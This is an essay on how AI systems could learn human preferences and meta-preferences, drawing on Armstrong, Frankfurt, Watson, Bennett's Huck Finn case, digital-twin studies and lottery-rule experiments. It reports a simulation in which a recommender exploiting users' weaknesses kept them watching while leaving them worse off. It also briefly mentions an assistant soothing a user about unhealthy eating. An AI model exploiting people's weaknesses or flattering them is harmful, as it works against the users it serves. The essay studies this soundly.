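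A researcher could use similar tests on the woman. Suppose a scanner finds a signal that rises as each clip ends. The signal might stand for how much she expects to enjoy the next clip, or for a craving that has little to do with enjoyment. Expected enjoyment is more plausible if the signal weakens after a run of dull clips, and craving is more plausible if it stays high. This would help with the identification question, but both of her friends could accept the finding and still disagree about the lock.

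### Preferences in mental models

Armstrong wants to use this kind of internal evidence to define preferences. People imagine situations and label some outcomes or actions in them as better than others. He calls an imagined comparison and its label a partial preference, or sometimes a proto-preference. The woman might imagine the next clip playing and label that better than a dark screen. She might also imagine herself without the craving and label that better than having it. The definition covers both first-order preferences and meta-preferences, which differ only in what she imagines. Each label also has a strength, which a system would need in order to combine them.

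The theorem doesn't rule this out, because people with the same policy can have different mental models. But Armstrong acknowledges that treating these labels as what a person's actual preferences are built from requires a normative assumption. Someone else could look at the same brain and identify the person's preferences with what gives her pleasure.

Armstrong's definition also affects which attitude takes priority. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he says that he doesn't currently see reflexes as embodying values, but that people's attitudes towards their reflexes are valid meta-preferences. If the woman lets the next clip play by reflex, without imagining anything, her watching expresses no preference, but her disapproval of it does. The same goes for the people who recoil from a disfigured stranger. Many of us would welcome that result in the stranger's case,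 but the definition produces it before anyone has weighed one attitude against the other.

A critic in the same discussion objects that partial preferences are no more identifiable than ordinary ones. People model each other, so one person's brain can contain labels that express somebody else's judgments. When the woman imagines what her stricter friend would say about the video, her brain labels watching as bad, but that label expresses the friend's opinion. A researcher would need to separate these borrowed judgments from her own. That could be especially hard with guilt, which may begin as somebody else's judgment and gradually become hers.

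The critic also expects most neuroscientists to say that they couldn't find these models in the brain now or in ten years. Armstrong concedes that his hopes for neuroscience are mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum for now, but he thinks neuroscience could confirm that people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias. The critic is still more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values.

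### Language models as judges of mistakes

Engineers may not need to search brains for the assumptions that people share, because people write them down all the time. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn from enormous amounts of text, including novels, advice columns, apologies and accounts of addiction. An engineer can describe the woman's nights to a language model and ask which of her actions she is likely to regret. It will probably give a sensible answer, although nobody has programmed it with a list of biases. It can also allow for context, such as whether someone is thanking a relative for a present.

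Armstrong wrote that "we just need to extract the normative assumptions that humans are already making". Language models seem to have extracted many of these assumptions already. A competent one would not conclude that the woman's only goal is to stand on one leg. For ordinary mistakes, then, the objection is probably right, and it makes the theorem less alarming in practice.

It's less clear how well these models predict what a particular person endorses. The closest tests use "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a specific person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that divided each twin's accuracy by the person's consistency over two weeks. For example, if someone repeats 80% of her answers and her twin gets 66% right, the twin scores about 0.83.

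Twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 0.66 on economic games, so they predicted what people said better than what they chose. But twins built only from demographics scored 0.74 on the survey. Much of that accuracy therefore required little knowledge of the individual. Survey answers are also mostly about the world, not about whether people approve of their own desires.

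Other tests found that twins are too rational. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the twins showed little anchoring when they could retrieve the relevant fact, and they did not reproduce several framing and sunk-cost effects. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins were too accurate about the definitions of fees to imitate real consumers. A model that fails to reproduce a mistake may still recognize it in a description, so these results count more against using twins to predict behavior than against using them to judge it.

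*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also found that the twins' average opinion about fairness was close to people's, but their opinions varied less. If people are divided about whether late-night viewing is a lapse, a model whose answers stay close to the average will understate that division.

These studies did not test whether a model can predict which of their own preferences people endorse. Researchers could test this by recording what people watch for a month, asking them afterwards which of the desires behind their viewing they would rather not have had, and checking how well a model predicts both the viewing and the answers. The regret study came closer, but it used phone and watch data rather than a language model.

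*Compass* (2026) lets people say what they want to see more of in a video feed and what they want to avoid, and a language model then sorts the videos. Compass users saw more of what they had asked for, and spent a larger share of their viewing time on it, than users of another system that also filtered out unwanted content. This is encouraging for making feeds follow stated preferences, but the users had to supply those preferences themselves.

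Suppose a future model could predict everyone's judgments perfectly. It could predict both that many people would call the woman's viewing a lapse and that many others would say she should stop feeling guilty. A developer could train the model to give the majority view, the woman's own view at noon, or the view of a panel of psychologists, but each option puts somebody's judgment ahead of somebody else's. The second *Normative assumptions* post makes a similar point about machine learning in general. An AI's training data consists of human answers of some sort, and different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in those answers very differently.

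### Labels for behavior

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions with the labels in semi-supervised learning, in which software learns from many unlabeled examples and a few labeled ones. Software may sort a thousand unlabeled photos of cats and dogs into two groups, but it needs a label to identify which group people call cats. The woman's behavior also falls into two groups, what she does at noon and what she does at midnight, but somebody has to supply the label "mistake".

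Some of Gorman and Armstrong's examples help with identification, such as the assumption that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are about priority, such as the assumption that moral values matter more than tastes, or that a system should remove a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, and note that programmers may add such assumptions without realizing it when they correct "obvious" errors in the data.

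A language model could produce thousands of labels about anger and insults that hardly anyone would dispute. It could just as easily label the woman's viewing as a mistake, and an engineer who checks only whether the labels sound reasonable might not notice that this label favors one side of her conflict.

Gorman and Armstrong also warn that learning people's weaknesses is dangerous in itself. They simulated a recommender that picks one video a day out of 1,000 and gains whenever the user watches to the end. Each user has five preferences, for things like genre and characters, and five irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes a video is

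P(finishes) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and her weaknesses. A recommender that knew both got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that always picked the video closest to their preferences got them to finish only about 46% and left them better off. An accurate account of the woman's weaknesses could likewise help a system protect her sleep, or help an app keep her awake.

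An engineer could swap the two labels without changing the predicted choices, as in Anwar and colleagues' model of temptation. Gorman and Armstrong decided that only preferences count towards the user's benefit from watching, which they set at 10 − 100Δ_R². That is reasonable for a simulation, but an engineer who learned from real viewing records would have to get the formula for benefit from another source.

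The engineer could ask the woman directly whether the phone should follow her craving or her wish to be rid of it. Her answer would be better evidence of what she thinks about this than her behavior on any number of nights. With better brain scans and language models, the engineer might also confirm that she is sincere and predict what she would say next year. But her answer would be another meta-preference, this time about how to settle the conflict, and the engineer would still need a reason to let it overrule the craving.

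## Should the meta-preference win?

The simplest reason for the meta-preference to win would be a general rule that a preference about another preference outranks the one it is about. The woman's wish would then win because it is about her craving, while the craving is only about the next clip. *Learning (meta-)preferences* adopts this rule as a working assumption. It models what a person wants as her revealed preferences adjusted by a bias term that depends only on her higher-order preferences, so nothing counts as a bias unless she regards it as one at some level.

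In everyday cases, letting the meta-preference win seems right. If a manager notices that he marks down applicants with foreign accents and wishes he didn't, hardly anyone would say that his prejudice deserves any weight in the hiring. If an addict hates his addiction, most people would also side with him against his craving.

### Making a desire one's own

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, explains why a rejected desire might count for nothing. Some philosophers hold that wanting something always gives a person at least a weak reason to pursue it. Frankfurt replies that the desire gives her "a problem", which is whether to accept or reject it. If she accepts it, satisfying it gets some place among her priorities, perhaps a low one, but if she rejects it, it gets none. He imagines having an unprompted desire to kill his beloved son. Firing a pistol would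 satisfy the desire, but he has no reason to fire, not even a weak one that his love outweighs.

In an earlier example, a night of videos was worth 2 to the woman and a night of sleep was worth 1. If she has rejected her desire for videos, Frankfurt's view suggests deleting the 2 rather than looking for something to outweigh it.

It can be hard to tell from the outside, though, whether someone has rejected a desire or only decided that something else matters more. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he doesn't think he is giving anything up. The other has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but still counts the abstinence as a loss. An engineer would have to find out which of them the woman resembles, perhaps by asking whether she would miss the videos.

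Frankfurt also thinks that what should matter to a person depends on the factual question of what they actually care about. He argues that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so nobody can work out what is important without already treating something as important. For him, caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it. Someone may willingly act on an urge to flick away a crumb without caring about doing so, because they wouldn't mind if the urge disappeared. By this test, the woman doesn't care about the videos, because she would be glad to stop wanting them. She does care about sleep if she would be sorry to lose interest in it.

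An engineer could in principle find out both of these things. But giving priority to what she cares about would still depend on accepting Frankfurt's view that caring is what makes things important. A friend who thinks her pleasure also matters could agree on what she cares about and still tell her to delete the lock.

### Why a higher level might have no extra authority

Watson's main objection is that a second-order volition is just another desire. Adding it to a conflict introduces another competing desire without explaining why that desire should win. The woman might wish not to act on her craving and be indifferent to whether this wish prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton is indifferent to which craving prevails. Frankfurt had already argued in 1971 that a decisive commitment to one desire "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question arises. Watson calls this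 arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go to a higher level.

He also thinks that Frankfurt describes deliberation the wrong way round. People usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires should win. At noon the woman may judge that sleep is better than another hour of videos, and therefore want her desire for sleep to prevail at midnight. Her second-order volition comes from that judgment and has no special authority of its own.

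Watson instead gives priority to a person's values, which are roughly the principles and goals she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. Guilt doesn't qualify just because people express it in moral language. Watson mentions people who have learned to think of divorce as wicked and still recoil from it, although they see no justification for staying married. The woman's guilt could be a leftover of this kind. If she can find nothing wrong with the videos when she is calm, Watson's view supports the friend who would delete the lock.

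His test still depends on choosing the calm moment. He observes that a strong desire can temporarily change what someone thinks is good, and that she will probably regret this later. But at midnight the woman may think that her noon self worries too much about work. To side with her noon self, we need a reason to think that she judges better at noon, not just differently.

Scanlon (2002) argues in *Reasons and Passions* that a desire usually includes the impression that something is a reason to act. In his example, a teacher hates a pupil's father and wants to deny the pupil a leading role in the school play. The pleasure the father would get keeps striking the teacher as a reason to refuse her the part, but on reflection the teacher judges that it is not a good reason. This judgment can correct the impression because both are about the same thing, much as measuring with a ruler can correct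 the impression that one line is longer than another.

At midnight, the next clip seems to the woman worth staying up for. If she judges at noon that it isn't, she has corrected the impression in Scanlon's sense. Her wish to be rid of the craving is separate from that judgment, because she could find the clips delightful and still want to be free of the craving, or find them worthless and not mind the craving. Scanlon's argument therefore supports her judgment about the clips, but not her meta-preference as such.

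Scanlon also thinks unreflective attitudes matter. He describes a husband who sincerely believes his wife's feelings are important but has to remind himself to consider them whenever he makes plans. She may appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish her interests occurred to him without it. In love and friendship, we want people to have certain immediate reactions, and approving of those reactions is not a full substitute for having them.

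### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In the cases that make the rule attractive, the lower-level desire is bad and the higher-level attitude is sensible. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses the reverse, using an episode from Mark Twain's novel. Huck is traveling by raft with his friend Jim, whom he is helping to escape from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will become legally free, Huck starts to feel guilty. He grew up in rural Missouri, where people treat slaves as ordinary property, and he thinks he is wronging Jim's owner, who never did him harm. When Jim says he would steal his own children out of slavery if he couldn't buy them, Huck decides to go ashore and turn him in.

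As Huck sets off, Jim calls him the only friend he has left, and Huck feels sick. Two men looking for runaway slaves then ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, and he says white. Afterwards he believes he did wrong because he was too weak to do his duty.

Huck's principle is about what to do, but his disapproval of the sympathy that stops him from following it is a meta-preference. A system that always put such disapproval first would help him turn Jim in. Talking to him calmly wouldn't prevent this because, as Bennett points out, Huck has many arguments for giving Jim up and only a feeling against it.

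Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler praised his men for remaining "decent fellows" while they carried out mass murder, meaning that they kept their human sympathies but acted against them. Bennett believes that Himmler felt this conflict himself and that it gave him nausea and stomach convulsions. Unlike Huck, Himmler acted on his principles rather than his sympathy.

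Bennett doesn't conclude that sympathy should always win. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor may be wrong to give in to her pity. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry, depressed or self-centered. Bennett refuses to give his sympathies a "blank cheque", but he wants people to check their principles against their sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but his feelings about what he saw there corrected a principle he had endorsed and turned him into a virtual pacifist.

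These cases refute the rule that the higher level always wins, but they don't show people how to recognize when they are in Huck's position. Because readers already reject slavery, they can see that Huck's principle is bad. Bennett admits that people can't coherently call their own morality bad, although they can expect that some of it needs improvement.

A narrower rule would let the meta-preference win only when nobody else is at risk. This would exclude Huck, whose conscience endangers Jim, but cover the woman, whose wish affects mainly herself. It would also cover Watson's man who blames his desires on the devil, since he harms only himself, yet many people would hesitate to help him suppress those desires.

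Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. According to *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), Bennett thinks the victory of sympathy over morality may be good but is also a victory of irrationality over reason. Nomy Arpaly, who made the case central to her account of moral praise, disagrees. She argues that Huck comes to see Jim as a person much like himself, and that Jim's personhood makes helping him right. Huck therefore acts for a good reason without recognizing it as one. James Montmarquet replies that Huck deserves no praise because he doesn't believe that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends praising him.

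An engineer doesn't have to decide whether Huck deserves praise, because a system would do better to follow his sympathy than his conscience even if the sympathy were only a lucky impulse. But if Arpaly is right, a first-order preference can reflect good reasons that the person's considered views leave out. The woman's midnight viewing might also reflect such reasons, for example if it is the only part of her day that isn't about work.

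Huck's case may also explain why the rule seems so natural. Experimental philosophers have found that when someone rejects one of her own desires, people tend to say the desire is part of her true self only if it is a good one. So people may side with the unwilling addict because they think his craving is bad, not because his disapproval is a meta-preference.

### Two desserts

A meta-preference can also go wrong when much less is at stake. Most people would endorse the rule that an option you don't take shouldn't reverse your choice between the others, the rule Sidney Morgenbesser broke when he ordered pie. *Learning (meta-)preferences* compares him with a guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. She takes the small piece when the plate holds only a small and a medium one, but switches to the medium piece if the host adds a large one.

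| Dessert | First offer | First choice | Added option | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie | Apple or blueberry | Apple | Cherry | Blueberry |
| Cake | Small or medium | Small | Large | Medium |

The guest breaks the same rule as Morgenbesser, but her choice is reasonable. The post explains this by a preference one level above her wish for consistency, which favors her good manners over that wish. On this account, the highest-level preference still wins, but an engineer who stopped at her wish for consistency would correct behavior that was already fine. Watson's view suggests a simpler explanation, that she judges politeness to be a good reason for leaving the largest piece.

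Describing the options more fully could save the consistency rule, but somebody would have to decide which differences matter. Taking the medium piece is greedy when it is the largest on the plate and polite when it isn't, so perhaps these are two different options. But Morgenbesser could likewise say that blueberry pie with cherry available differs from blueberry pie without it. With enough detail, no choice would ever break the rule. The rule itself gives no basis for counting greed as a relevant difference but not the availability of cherry pie.

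The strength of a preference also seems relevant. Franklin and colleagues write that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. If a man loves opera, his occasional wish for cheaper tastes is not a good reason to keep him from going. *Learning (meta-)preferences* puts higher levels first, partly because it isn't clear how weights would work, but the post raises a similar doubt about this assumption. It says that a wish to stop procrastinating is good only if stopping doesn't reduce imagination too much.

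### Where the levels stop

If each level of preference overrules the one below it, the result can depend on where an engineer stops adding levels. *Learning (meta-)preferences* allows only three levels above ordinary preferences, because an unlimited series might never settle on an answer.

Frankfurt tried twice more to explain why a person can stop without being arbitrary. Peeters (2016) describes both attempts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt first compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. You could always check it again, but stopping isn't arbitrary if your results agree and you have no reason to expect another check to differ. Similarly, a person can stop when she finds no conflict or doubt about which desire she wants to act on.

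The comparison is helpful up to a point. Checking a sum repeatedly gives evidence about the result because a sum has a correct answer whatever the person thinks. If the woman keeps disapproving of her craving, her disapproval is stable, but stable principles can be wrong, as Himmler's were.

In 1992, Frankfurt added that identification requires satisfaction, which he defined as the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. Satisfaction is not another desire, so it doesn't need a higher desire to support it. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak a requirement and that it conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of people as active. In later lectures, Frankfurt allows that someone may accept a desire "in weary resignation". He also treats a person's present effort to manage herself as what matters, not how she came to have her desires. The user whose AI assistant soothed her worries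 about her diet could therefore count as fully identified with her bad eating habits.

Rejecting a desire can also do harm. Peeters reports an objection by the philosopher David Velleman about a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Velleman argues that disowning the hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends, made the patient ill. Frankfurt replied that rejecting a desire, unlike repressing it, does not hide it from consciousness. One patient, interpreted through Freud's theory, is weak evidence about people in general. But an engineer would want to know whether helping the woman reject her craving as not her own would make her feel better or worse.

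Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the endless levels. One looks for a fixed point, a set of standards that approves of itself. Let F(s) be the standards that a person would approve of if she judged by standards s. Then a fixed point satisfies

F(s) = s

Going up another level changes nothing at a fixed point, because the same mind applies the same standards and gets the same answer. But there may be no fixed point, or more than one. The woman may approve of being a planner if she starts out thinking that plans matter most, or of being spontaneous if she starts out thinking that spontaneity does. Both outlooks could be fixed points, and her own approval wouldn't decide between them. Steiner would prefer a fixed point that also agrees with ordinary human judgments in easy cases. This could rule out Himmler's standards,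 but perhaps neither of the woman's outlooks.

The other way starts from her first-order preferences and treats each higher level as a correction to the result so far. Suppose her behavior suggests an hour of videos a night. Her disapproval takes off 30 minutes, her feeling that she is too hard on herself restores 15, and each further level reverses half of the previous correction:

60 − 30 + 15 − 7.5 + … = 40 minutes

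The first four terms give 37.5 minutes, so an engineer could stop there and be wrong by only 2.5 minutes. But the corrections may not shrink. If each were as large as the one before, the total would alternate between 60 and 30 forever. The cake example shows this risk, because good manners cancel the wish for consistency completely.

Starting from behavior also favors the lower-level preference. This method leaves the woman with 40 minutes of videos, while a strict reading of Frankfurt would leave her with none if she has truly rejected the desire.

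### Asking a better-informed self

Perhaps the trouble lies in relying on the attitudes people happen to have. Many philosophers have suggested that what is good for someone is what she would want if she had all the relevant information. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

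This definition gives priority to a hypothetical meta-preference. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual self because their needs differ. For example, the actual Lonnie might have reason to read a book about dehydration, but the informed Lonnie would not.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they don't. For example, suppose a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. An AI that knows the diamond is in box B should give him box B.

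Lonnie and the man with the boxes make factual mistakes. The woman already knows how tired she will be, so better information probably wouldn't resolve her conflict. Yudkowsky's last condition could resolve it, because she wishes to be someone who doesn't want the videos. But this condition puts her meta-preference first by definition, which doesn't explain why it should come first.

Franklin and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. They argue that theories of idealized preferences already rely on meta-preferences, because these theories typically define idealized preferences as what someone would want with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional and lively parts of their lives, and Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional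 ones. Someone who feels most herself late at night could reasonably ask why the preferences she has when calm should override the ones she has then.

The objection is weaker against some conditions than others. Almost everyone wants to be corrected when a factual mistake gets in the way of their goals. Lonnie can be glad that somebody warned him about the milk without having a theory of rationality. Frankfurt also allows that what matters to us might depend on what we would care about if we were properly acquainted with it.

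Even here there are exceptions. *Learning (meta-)preferences* mentions people who want to keep certain beliefs, such as religious ones, and some people decline to learn whether they carry a gene for an incurable disease. Telling Lonnie about the milk is still much less controversial than telling him every fact there is. Information also doesn't always improve a person's aims. When Himmler's physician objected to the suffering that the murder of the Jews would cause, Himmler answered that he knew about it. That knowledge didn't change his mind, though correcting his false beliefs about race might have.

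Another difficulty is that the result of reflection may depend on the order in which it happens. An idealized version of the woman might try two ways of living for a year each. In one, she keeps regular hours and comes to value feeling rested, and in the other, she watches videos without guilt and comes to value not worrying about her habits. If she starts with regular hours, the year of videos may feel like a decline, but if she starts with the videos, regular hours may feel like a punishment. She ends up with the same information in either order, but may reach opposite conclusions.

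One proposed remedy is for the idealized self to forget each life before trying the next, then remember them all at the end, but she would still have to weigh the memories with some particular temperament. Another is to simulate her trying the lives in many different orders and trust only the conclusions that most of the simulations share. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly treats unpredictability in what a person would want as a reason for caution. Comparing many orders would probably give a clear answer about Lonnie's milk, but perhaps not about the woman's videos.

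After enough learning and reflection, the idealized self might also lose interest in the woman's friends, work and sense of humor. She might be wiser than the woman and still be a poor judge of what is good for someone with those attachments. Railton's version reduces this problem by asking what the idealized self would want for the actual person, but her answer could still depend on values the actual person doesn't share.

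One reply is to limit how far the idealization goes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. A wish the woman would accept after a short conversation is close, while one she could understand only after years of study is distant. *Learning (meta-)preferences* similarly recommends staying close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about.

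These limits make it less likely that a stranger will run someone's life, but they also exclude some real improvements. Huck has no idea that slavery itself might be wrong, so changing his principle could take far more than a short conversation. An engineer who kept the idealized Huck close to his strongest meta-preferences might keep the one in favor of turning Jim in.

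## What do people do when their choices break rules they endorse?

An engineer who distrusts appeals to a person's idealised self could show the actual person the conflict and let them settle it. Economists have run experiments like this since the 1960s, using lotteries instead of cravings. In recent experiments, people say which general rules they want their choices to follow, choose between lotteries, and then see where their choices broke those rules. Wanting your choices to follow a rule is a meta-preference because it is a preference about how to choose, not about any particular lottery.

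### Two rules and how people break them

Transitivity requires someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z as well. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used these three lotteries, in which a random draw determines the column that pays:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
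| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates finding out that the other option would have paid much more can have preferences that run in a circle. Offered X or Y, she takes Y, because in the middle column X would leave her with €5 when she could have had €14. Offered Y or Z, she takes Z, because in the last column Y pays €3 and Z pays €9. But offered X or Z, she takes X, because in the first column Z would cost her €15. In an earlier experiment with half these amounts, in pounds, 21 of 100 people chose this way.

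Someone who prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z might still wish she didn't. If she would pay a cent for each swap she prefers, somebody could lead her from X to Y to Z and back to X, leaving her three cents poorer.

Independence is about mixing lotteries. If someone prefers one lottery to another, she should still prefer it after both are combined with the same third lottery in the same proportions. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to this rule. Suppose there are 100 numbered tickets, and she draws one:

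| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

She chooses between A and B, and then between C and D. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whatever she chooses. If she covers up that column, the two pairs look identical, so independence requires her to choose either A and C or B and D. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset of more than 2,000 people, includes both pairs, each given to a separate group. In the first round, 69.2% chose A over B and 57.2% chose D over C. If the groups were alike, at least 26% of people would choose both A and D, which violates independence.

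Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice includes a version of this rule, chose A and D himself. After thinking it over, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais was arguing about "the rational man", not just reporting how people behave.

Allais's side has some merit. Someone who takes B and wins nothing knows that A would have made her a millionaire, but someone who takes D and wins nothing would, in 89 cases out of 90, have won nothing with C either. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows, for a similar pair of choices, that the usual pattern does not violate independence if an outcome includes what the person would have received from the other option. As with the guest and the cake, whether a choice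 breaks the rule depends on how fully one describes the options.

### Change the choice, drop the rule, or keep both

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, decide for themselves. The experiment covered transitivity, independence and four other rules:

- Unchosen options: removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. This is the rule Sidney Morgenbesser broke when he switched pies.
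- Dominance: if one lottery gives a better chance of reaching every prize level, take it.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing it with a different shared part should not change your choice. Choosing A and D breaks this rule directly.
- Consistency: if you face the same choice twice, choose the same way.

Nielsen and Rehbeck explained the rules with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine their choice or to make the relevant choice themselves. Any one of these decisions might determine which lottery they played for money. Participants earned about $14 on average, including $7 for showing up.

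People might accept any rule that an experimenter offers, or accept one to save effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore paired each rule with a control rule that stated the opposite, such as "if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, take Z over X". Participants accepted the ordinary rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10%.

They then made 33 lottery choices, many taken from studies in which people had broken the rules. Endorsing a rule didn't help them follow it. People broke the rules 30% of the time when they had chosen them and 24% of the time when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

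Finally, they saw each conflict on a screen, with the rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was:

| Rule | People who chose it | Conflicts | Changed lottery choice | Dropped rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchosen options | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
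| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | About 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or made changes that still broke the rule. When they resolved a conflict by changing only one of the two, they kept the rule and changed their choices almost four times out of five. With the opposite rules, they dropped the rule more often (35%) than they changed their lottery choices (20%). Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but do not claim that violations are mistakes in general.

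The dominance row is odd. One of the choices was between these two lotteries:

- 10% chance of $2, 5% chance of $16, 85% chance of $19
- 5% chance of $2, 5% chance of $3, 90% chance of $19

The second is better. Both give a 90% chance of at least $16, but the second gives a higher chance of $19 and a lower chance of only $2. The first looks attractive to someone who compares the lotteries line by line and notices $16 in the first against $3 in the second, but it is hard to think of a good reason for preferring the first. Yet participants left about half of their dominance conflicts unchanged, and in another fifth they gave up the rule. Many of them probably didn't see what was wrong, even with an explanation on the screen. So we can't assume that someone who keeps a choice that violates a rule has thought about the rule and rejected it.

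Some participants may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. The share left unresolved rose from 31% at the first opportunity for a given rule to 40% at the last, which could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where making one's own choice instead of following a rule cost $1, it rose from 33% to 65%, which is almost certainly not chance. Others may have had a better reason for keeping both the rule and the choice that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that someone can want a rule in general and also want an exception to it, without having to give up either.

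Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, and the results were much less favourable to the rule. Three quarters chose independence and one quarter chose its opposite. When their lottery choices conflicted with independence, people changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. People were therefore as willing to change their choices to fit a rule designed to be unappealing as to fit the one economists recommend.

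The online participants also took a test of whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer. Those with below-average scores sided with independence more often than they dropped it (36% to 17%). Those with above-average scores were about evenly split (27% to 30%). This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that the most reflective people are the most likely to accept the rule.

### People who keep breaking the rule

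Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran an early experiment of this kind in 1974. They asked people to make choices like Allais's, gave them written arguments about those choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. But the study had only 29 participants, and the choices were hypothetical.

Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the test with more people and real money. Participants read an argument against the choice they had just made, so those who had followed the rule could read a case for breaking it. Many who had broken the rule continued to break it. Further thought also led some people away from the rule, and choices made after the arguments leaned systematically towards Allais's pattern, which earlier choices had not.

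Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure because they suspected that it favoured the rules. Their experiment, at the University of Bonn, covered dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look good by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". They used lotteries that might give people a reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. They let everyone revise everything, including people who had rejected a rule at the start, and showed all the choices relevant to a rule together.

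Support for the rules was weaker. Among participants, 83% still supported dominance, but 68% supported transitivity, 54% consistency and only 40% branch independence. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* also reports that about 70% of violations were intentional, though that figure needs some explanation.

The main analysis covers 237 people and four rules, which makes 948 cases. In 561 of them, the person never broke the rule. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Only 240 cases fit one of these descriptions, and 167 of those were intentional, which gives the 70% figure. But people initially broke a rule in 380 cases, of which 44% were intentional, 19% were mistakes, and 37% were unclear. The unclear cases include people who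 corrected their choices without endorsing the rule, and others who endorsed the rule but kept breaking it.

*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, a conference summary, reports the same weaker support for the rules. It appears to describe an early stage of this experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had chosen the rule. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of clear cases that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but someone who never wanted to follow transitivity has no conflict between a preference and a meta-preference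 when she breaks it. The woman with the phone does have such a conflict, so the restricted figures are the relevant ones for her.

But counting can't explain the whole difference in results. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's categories to another 112 people, who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format. In 95 conflicts with rules they had endorsed, these people changed their lottery choices only 11% of the time, dropped the rule 36% of the time, and kept both their choices and the rule 52% of the time. Nobody in this group broke dominance, so the fairest comparison is with Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for the other three rules, where participants changed their lottery choices in about 70% of conflicts and dropped the rule in about 2%.

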